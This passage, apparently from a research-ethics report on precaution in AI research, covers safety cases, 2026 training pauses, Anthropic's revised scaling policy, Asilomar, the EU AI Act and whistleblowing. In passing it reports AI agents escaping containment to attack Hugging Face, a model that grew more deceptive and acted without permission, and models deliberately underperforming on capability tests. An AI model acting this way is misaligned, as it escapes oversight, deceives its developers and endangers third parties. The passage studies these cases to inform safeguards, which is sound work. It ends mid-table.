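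Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants to an AI grant programme had to describe the risks of their project to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel from several disciplines then discussed the statement with them, and they received no money until they had completed the process. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the first year. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the review again, and 58 per cent felt that it had influenced the design of their project.

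The second figure has a wide 95 per cent range, from 37 to 77 per cent, because few people answered. It also comes from researchers judging their own work, with no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the review prevented any harm. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, stakeholder involvement, misuse, and who was represented in the data. These are sensible concerns, but a panel that focused on them might not ask whether the experiment could get out of the laboratory.

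NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, took a lighter approach. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, and the following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of the 2020 statements and found that they differed in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. Authors wrote these statements when they submitted a finished paper, too late to change how they ran their experiments, whereas the Stanford panel met researchers before they received funding.

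The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI is better evidence that outsiders can find dangerous faults, because the reviewers reported specific weaknesses in working systems. They had technical skill and access to the systems, which most ethics panels lack. The review still fell short because the fixes went unverified, and reviewers who cannot return to check have to rely on the group's own account.

### A safety case before the run

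Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify putting a system into use, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, including training, so that a developer would have to explain why a system is safe enough to build. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, which requires a prior moral judgement about which risks are acceptable.

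On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

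*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The written case for a run must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

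OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them, and wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the full version would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice. One weakness is that everyone with a veto works for the company and shares its interest in finishing the run.

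A safety case is also unreliable if its premises are false. Before July, OpenAI would presumably have written that its agents worked separately and had no internet access, because it intended this. Anyone who accepted those premises could have found the rest of the argument convincing. The dissent report is therefore the most useful part for a small group to copy, as long as its author challenges the premises as well as the reasoning. Writing one might take a colleague two or three days.

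### The "cannot rule out" rule

Stronger safeguards cost money, so a developer needs a rule for when to apply them. Several companies have applied them once tests could no longer show that a model lacked a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for tests to show that it had one. In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Anthropic said that a model has triggered its evaluations when developers "are unable to rule out the possibility" that the model could cause a catastrophe, even if it actually could not.

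Anthropic followed this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, which added protection against theft of the model's weights and against help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Hong and colleagues' trial, which used models from about that time, was inconclusive and would have done little to settle the question.

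In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, and called its approach precautionary. By December it was planning as though any new model might pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*.

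The next case concerned research as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the top level on its scale. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for any work with the model. Much of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. *Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September the company concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have worked with Astra under weaker safeguards for another 25 days. We cannot estimate from this one case how often the same rule would restrict work on models that turn out to be below the Critical level.

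Taken literally, the rule is stricter than COMEST's wording, which requires scientific grounds for thinking a harm plausible. It would apply to any harm that nobody can rule out, however far-fetched, and so would face Manson's objection about mere possibilities. In practice, the companies have applied it to a specified harm after a model's test results came close to a threshold they had already defined. This seems to satisfy COMEST's requirement, because the test results are evidence that the harm is plausible, and the rule then determines whether the remaining doubt counts for or against precautions.

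The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since those with weak tests can rule out little and must accept more safeguards. For this to work, a clean result must count as ruling out a problem only when the test could have found it. To rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, for example, the university group would need about 3,000 clean runs. Anthropic's paper also considers models that might deliberately do badly in capability tests. If developers can't exclude that possibility, they can't use a poor score to rule out a capability.

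The companies set the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Disrupting one hospital would fall far below this threshold, though the university group has judged it morally unacceptable. OpenAI states that its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Still, a research group that adopted OpenAI's threshold would exclude the harm it should worry about most.

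Companies know their models better than anyone, so it makes sense for them to design the tests. But deciding how many deaths count as severe is not a technical question, and COMEST wanted people outside the laboratory to help make such decisions. A developer that sets the threshold for severe harm, runs the tests and interprets the results can also change the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Publishing the threshold before testing would at least make any change visible.

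### The pauses of 2026

A pause protects against a danger that developers have noticed but not yet fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both used this measure in 2026.

| Pause | Reason given | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be Critical | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
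| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard of security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI had already taken a more drastic step when it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down the service that provided training environments on 20 July. It then reopened research workloads one by one as they met the new requirements. *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted.

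All the OpenAI pauses in the table have ended, but Anthropic's was still in effect in early December. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The pause covers only pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and smaller internal research continues, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

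Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without asking permission. Holding back a product protects its users but does little about harm during research, and OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base.

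Along with its delay, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This gives staff time to examine the model before it influences its successors, though two weeks may not be long enough to find a fault that appears only in long runs.

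Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its work is good enough to resume. It therefore relies on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, where false statements carry legal risk, and accepts that Anthropic did postpone something because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We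 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects instead that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

How much a pause achieves depends on what people do during it. OpenAI spent its eleven-day pause in September attacking and repairing its own defences, and found flaws that could have caused another escape and that waiting alone would not have revealed. A research group that pauses should also write down what has to be true before it starts again, and preferably let someone else decide when those conditions are met.

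### Giving up the work or changing its goal

If no precaution is good enough, the only option left is not to do the research. This prevents any harm the project could cause directly, but gives up whatever it could have found. It also has limited effect if another laboratory does the same work less carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The argument about rivals is weaker for a single university project, because no foreign government is racing to complete it.

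Researchers can also keep working on the same subject but change what they aim to build. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use the precautionary principle to argue for AI that is not an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals in the world. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. The system would learn to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate or please them.

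Such a system could help with research and also act as a safeguard on agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block it if the chance was above a threshold that somebody would still have to choose.

This is a moderate use of the principle. Bengio and colleagues look for a way to keep much of the benefit of AI, rather than concluding from a plausible catastrophe that all AI research must stop. The Health Council of the Netherlands had observed that people are more willing to take precautions when a safer alternative exists. In 2025, though, the alternative Bengio and colleagues proposed was a research plan, not a working system.

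Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents, but they would accept partly autonomous ones and want better ways to keep people in control of them. The broader of their two definitions of a fully autonomous agent would cover coding agents that programmers now use every day, while the narrower one would probably let the university group go ahead inside a well-built sandbox.

The main objection to both proposals is that agents are useful because they act. A system that only answers questions leaves a person to carry out every step, and an agent that waits for approval can work no faster than the person approving its actions. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete passive systems, both for this reason and because a system that can choose its own experiments learns more. If he is right, a laboratory that gives up agents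 may fall behind its competitors without reducing the number of agents in use.

A second objection is that a system may not stay non-agentic. Someone could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out each answer. The combination would be an agent, even if neither part was one. Training might also produce unintended goals. Bengio and colleagues try to reduce that risk through how the system learns, but no training method can stop a user from adding such a program. The builders would have to control access to the system, much as they would with an agent. The system would still be safer in one respect, because it would do nothing in the world until somebody added the program, whereas an agent can leave its scope without anyone's help.

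The university group's choice depends on what it wants to learn. If it mainly wants to know which papers can be reproduced, it can use a system that drafts the code for a person to check and run, and it has no good reason to accept the risks of an agent that runs for days. If it wants to know how agents behave when nobody is watching, it has to use an agent.

### Precautions for the example project

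Suppose that the group wants to study the agent's behaviour. It might choose these measures.

| Measure | What the group does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower task | Uses 50 chosen papers and gives full marks for a well-supported report of failure | Removes a known reason to cheat, at little cost |
| Isolation | Copies the papers, data and software into a sandbox with no outside connection and no real passwords | Blocks the route to the hospital |
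| Monitoring | Has a program watch for listed actions and stop the run if nobody answers an alert in 30 minutes | Isolation may have unknown flaws, and nobody watches overnight |
| Small steps | Runs one agent for an hour, then a day with an evening check, then three days alone | Allows unsupervised work only after the shorter runs |
| Stopping rule | Ends a run if the agent tries to leave the sandbox, use a password nobody gave it or alter its records | Each is an early step towards harm and easy to recognise |
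| Independent review | Asks a security engineer from outside the department to test the sandbox and approve each stage | The group wants to run the agent, and the engineer has no stake in it |
| Safety case | Writes a few pages for each stage, with a dissent report | Exposes false premises before they matter |

The second measure, isolation, is the most important because the hospital harm requires a connection, which the agent will not have. The group could reasonably drop the evening check if monitoring works well in the short runs, but it should keep the agent isolated even after a good result.

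The table does not include pausing or abandoning the project, because working in stages is less burdensome and is enough as long as the engineer finds the sandbox sound. If she does not, or if a comparable agent escapes from a similar sandbox elsewhere, the group should stop until it has addressed the problem in a new safety case. If the university cannot pay for proper isolation, the group should reduce the project to runs that a person supervises throughout. NENT rules out moving part of the research to a country with lower safety standards.

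These measures do little to prevent the last two harms on the group's list, mass surveillance and a permanent loss of control, because both would come from what other people build with the published method. The group therefore needs to decide separately how much of the method to release. It should decide before the three-day runs, while it has no striking result that it is eager to publish.

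## Acting with other laboratories and governments

The university group can keep its agent off the hospital's network, but it cannot control what other laboratories run. Guideline 10 requires researchers to work with other parties "where relevant", and NENT leaves them to judge when that is. The useful partners for preventing harm to the hospital are local, such as its engineers and the people who run the shared network. Mass surveillance and a permanent loss of control depend on what many laboratories do, so precautions against them have to involve other researchers, funders and governments.

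### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Suppose five laboratories each run a project with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance that all five avoid an accident is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 per cent, which leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one. If one laboratory abstains and the other four continue, that chance falls only to 7.8 per cent.

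If one of the five laboratories abstains, the expected number of accidents falls by a fifth, from 0.10 to 0.08, but the public still faces most of the risk. If all five kept their projects but halved their risk, the chance of an accident would be 4.9 per cent. Moderate precautions by every laboratory would therefore reduce the risk more than one laboratory's abstention, without anyone having to give up the research.

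Cooperation matters even more when one laboratory is careless. If its risk is 10 per cent and the other four stay at 2 per cent, the chance of an accident is 17 per cent. A careful laboratory that abstains lowers this to 15.3 per cent. If it instead persuades the careless one to adopt its standards, the chance falls to 9.6 per cent.

Accidents at different laboratories may not be independent, because laboratories often use the same software. Suppose five laboratories each have a 2 per cent chance of an accident. In the extreme case, where one hidden flaw would cause an accident at all of them or at none, the chance of at least one accident is still 2 per cent if one laboratory quietly stops. That laboratory would do far more good by finding the flaw and telling the others.

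If each of five groups independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". A group that learns that others have declined an experiment should find out why before concluding that they were too cautious.

### "If we do not, others will"

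Researchers often defend risky work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. How good this defence is depends partly on substitution, meaning how much of the work others would take over and how carefully they would do it. If one of the five laboratories abstains and the other four take on its work, each one's risk of an accident might rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The combined chance of an accident would then be 9.6 per cent, the same as when all five did the work. If the four rush and each one's risk rises to 3 per cent, abstaining increases the combined chance to 11.5 per cent.

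The effect of abstaining also depends on whether other laboratories follow the example. If two of the other four halve their risk in response, and nobody takes over the abstaining laboratory's work, the chance of harm falls to 5.9 per cent. People who use the defence tend to assume that someone else would do all of the work and that no other laboratory would be influenced, and they rarely give evidence for either assumption. A reviewer could ask the university group which laboratory would otherwise run its project, when, and with what safeguards. If the group can't answer, it has no reason to think that abstaining would be pointless.

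The defence that someone else would do the same thing anyway may not excuse the person who uses it, even if it is true. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Someone who counts only outcomes has to tell George to accept. Williams thought this left out George's special responsibility for what he himself does. Likewise, if a research group's agent breaks into a server, the server's owner still has a complaint, even if another group's agent would have done the same a month later.

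The defence that other laboratories will carry on anyway is no reason to refuse a joint agreement. Each of five laboratories may truthfully say that the other four would continue if it stopped alone, but under an agreement they would stop too. A laboratory that sincerely relies on this defence should therefore say publicly what it would give up if the others did the same.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

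Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with ones that depend on the company's competitors.

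Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development mainly because other developers might not pause too. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

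Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

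Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. This is also a precautionary argument, with the loss of careful developers as the plausible but uncertain harm. It deserves the same scrutiny as any other claim of harm, and Anthropic supported it with reasoning rather than evidence.

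An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead in highly capable models | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

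A laboratory in Anthropic's position ought to make these conditional offers. But the table has no row for a close race against careless competitors, when people most need someone to slow down. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the appendix.

Supporters and critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the update, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It grants that people could easily get the impression of a binding pledge. A commenter on the LessWrong version quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said a developer would delay "if needed", and found it odd to read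 this as "unless others are not delaying". They admitted that the wording did not explicitly promise that one company would pause alone.

Anthropic's history suggests that one laboratory can influence others. GovAI found that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its policy, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Nobody can say how much the pause pledge contributed. Anthropic also delayed training its next model in November without waiting for its competitors, so it was evidently able to accept a delay of at least six weeks.

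### The precedent of Asilomar

Biologists have coordinated a pause before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people, though nobody had shown that this would happen. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause until February 1975, when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

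The participants agreed that most of the work should resume under containment that matched its estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants also agreed to postpone some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence accumulated that the early fears had been too great.

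Asilomar shows that researchers can act together on a plausible harm before it is proven, and loosen the precautions later. The cooperation there required favourable conditions as well as goodwill. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, little money depended on it yet, and the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored its rules. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

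AI companies pay for their own research, so no public funder has the same power over them. University groups are much closer to the biologists' position. A research council could make funding for work on autonomous agents conditional on containment, and applicants could ask it to do so. The condition would also protect careful groups from losing out to less careful ones.

### Calls to slow down, and the replies

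In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months, but none did. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

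Those terms put a high burden of proof on developers, since a sizeable minority of experts with doubts could keep the prohibition in place. That may be right for an irreversible harm. But the statement covers only superintelligence, so it would not have stopped any of the systems involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, linking the phrase in its title to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the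 guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He would not stop training altogether. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a model that had reached a certain capability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

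*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Elon Musk's version was much weaker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not reduce the risks of training and testing.

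Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that the country would not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

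By early December 2026 the results were uneven.

| Proposal | What had followed |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in each company | Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI promised similar access |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord; Amodei outlined principles for binding legislation |
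| Agreements with authoritarian governments | The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

The evaluators are the most concrete result, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

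In November Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if the law applied to everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

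### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A joint slowdown may be illegal in the United States even if everyone involved wants to prevent harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may forbid such agreements. A statute on joint research offers only partial protection, so Amodei asked for a limited antitrust exemption.

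Critics suspect a cartel. Il Foglio argues that a limit Anthropic places on itself becomes a competitive advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that only large, established companies could afford to comply. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes structuring safety talks between the companies instead.

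Companies can profit from rules that are needed, so a commercial motive for supporting a rule doesn't show that the harm is implausible. But it is a good reason to have someone other than the companies write the terms. Karpf (2026) makes this his main objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate, while trying to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

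Sharing safety findings probably carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pace of development, because it doesn't limit anyone's output. The university group could tell other laboratories how its agent tried to leave the sandbox, and it wouldn't have to discuss anyone's release dates.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves to research ethics

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 largely exempts research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The university group's agent probably falls under article 2(6), and a company's training runs for a future product under article 2(8). The July 2026 harm came from that kind of activity.

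The exclusion for systems whose sole purpose is research does not cover a system that also serves customers, and a commercial AI tool is still subject to the Act when a scientist uses it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a company that starts using a new model for its ordinary work may no longer be excluded, even if it never sells the model. Other EU law, such as data protection law, applies even to excluded research.

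The exclusion in article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A group that moved its agent from a sandbox to the open network might lose that exclusion, though it could still argue that article 2(6) applies. Even without an exclusion, the group might have few duties, because the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or policing. A general research agent may not be classed as high-risk.

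Lawmakers included the research exclusion because regulators would struggle to approve experiments whose results nobody knows yet, and because many experiments are harmless. But the Act therefore requires almost nothing during the riskiest part of some projects. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards, though a recital creates no enforceable duty on its own. Guideline 10 and similar rules are such standards, and the exclusion leaves them in place, so a university is mistaken if it treats them as optional because "the AI Act doesn't apply".

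### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI even without a new treaty. They hold that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment to threats to humanity's existence. Human rights law also obliges states to take active steps to protect life. If the precautionary principle governs how they do so, states must not wait for proof that AI could cause human extinction before regulating it.

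The argument would fill a gap. Druzin and colleagues note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, does not specifically address the risk of extinction. But the premise about precaution is disputable, and they acknowledge that the principle's legal contours are still debated. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether precaution had become a general rule of international law. In 2011 an international tribunal's seabed chamber found only a trend in that direction. Both cases concerned health and the environment, the principle's traditional subjects.

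Applying the right to life is also difficult. The UN Human Rights Committee has interpreted it as requiring protection against "reasonably foreseeable" threats. An AI agent disrupting a hospital already seems to meet that description. Human extinction fits less clearly, since there is no scientific consensus that AI poses that threat. China, which has some of the leading AI developers, has signed but never ratified the main treaty that guarantees the right.

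Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would probably find only that states must do something. A state could claim to comply by funding safety research or asking companies for reports. Because the duty would fall on states, a researcher could not satisfy guideline 10 by citing that duty. The argument is more useful for persuading a ministry that it needs to justify inaction.

### When an institution will not act

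Suppose a doctoral student in the university group learns that her supervisor plans to connect the agent to the shared network before the security engineer has approved it. Under Guideline 21, researchers have the opportunity, and in some circumstances a duty, to report matters they believe conflict with research ethics. NENT's definition of "whistleblowing" covers social and environmental effects as well as scientific misconduct.

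The guideline requires her to assess whether she has grounds for a report, and how reporting or staying silent would affect her, the supervisor, the university and society. She must then find the channel most likely to resolve the problem with the least conflict. She might first point out the missing approval to the supervisor, then go to the head of department, and then use the university's reporting system. If the run starts tonight and there is no time for these steps, she should go straight to someone who can stop it. NENT also accepts requests to assess specific cases, but it has no power to halt an experiment.

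Under guideline 22, the university must have independent mechanisms that support employees who report, and must protect both them and the people they accuse from unreasonable reactions. Some companies have made similar promises. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises protection from retaliation. It also bars non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These are company commitments, and Anthropic can revise its policy, as it has done before.

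Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on where they work and what they report. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act. Even a dangerous experiment may break none of these laws if the Act excludes it, so the directive may not protect someone who reports it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees of large developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks.

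Norway's Working Environment Act suits precaution better because it lets employees report conditions that conflict with their employer's written ethical guidelines or with widely accepted ethical norms. It gives danger to life or health as an example, and it forbids retaliation. Employees may always report to their employer or a public authority. They may go to the media only if the matter is of public interest and they have already reported it internally or have reason to think that doing so would be inappropriate. A doctoral student with an employment contract has this protection. A visiting researcher or a master's student should check whether the Act covers them before relying on it.

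The student can also refuse to start the run herself, or resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. Alberto credits this with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream. Most people who resign get no such attention, and they lose access to the evidence. If the student thinks the run is dangerous, she will usually do more good by telling the security engineer and the hospital's network staff before she resigns.

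## Communicating the risk

The group's precautions should keep its agent out of the hospital's systems, but the hospital's staff can't judge those precautions or add their own unless the group tells them about the project.

NENT's guideline 9 requires researchers to make clear how precise and how uncertain their results are and where the results stop being valid. They must also try to point out risks that matter for how others use the results. Guideline 2 makes them responsible for contributing to public debate and for giving a balanced picture of disagreements that have a professional basis. Guideline 11 requires them to be open about funding, outside positions and relationships that might influence their work, and to make clear whether they are speaking as researchers. Under guideline 24, people who join a debate outside their expertise should not use their titles or their institution's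 name to give their opinions more weight.

NENT asks AI researchers to describe the risks in their own field, and notes that they know best how far development has come. They have less authority on effects outside that field. A computer scientist can report how often her agent acts outside its scope, but a hospital's doctors know better how an hour without patient records would affect care. Nobody has all the expertise relevant to the largest risks. Someone who warns about a permanent loss of control over AI draws on machine learning, computer security and politics, and should tell readers which of these she knows from her own work.

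### Moral panic and under-communication

NENT's 2019 statement describes two ways public discussion of AI goes wrong. The first is "moral panic", a term the sociologist Stanley Cohen made famous in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers inflated fights between mods and rockers into a threat to society. NENT had in mind accounts of AI that dwell on superintelligence. The second is under-communication, when people seeking money for research and development exaggerate the opportunities and play down the risks.

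A researcher who is tired of headlines about superintelligence can easily under-communicate risk by leaving it out altogether. "Moral panic" is also a convenient label for an unexamined warning. The label fits only if the alarm is out of proportion to the harm, and judging that requires assessing the harm.

NENT associates the search for funding with playing down risk, but funding can also give researchers a reason to exaggerate it. Some charities and companies now pay for research on AI catastrophes, and applicants benefit from making the risks sound frightening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites critics who think that talk of existential risk serves the interests of technology companies.

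Optimistic accounts of AI can change which policies people support. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, reduced their support for regulation and increased their support for subsidies. The experiment concerned only environmental effects, but with its results in mind, a reviewer could compare what the university group told its funder with what it tells the hospital, to check that both accounts describe the same project.

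### The parts of a risk statement

A good risk statement has seven parts, and each has a typical fault.

| Part | What it covers | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
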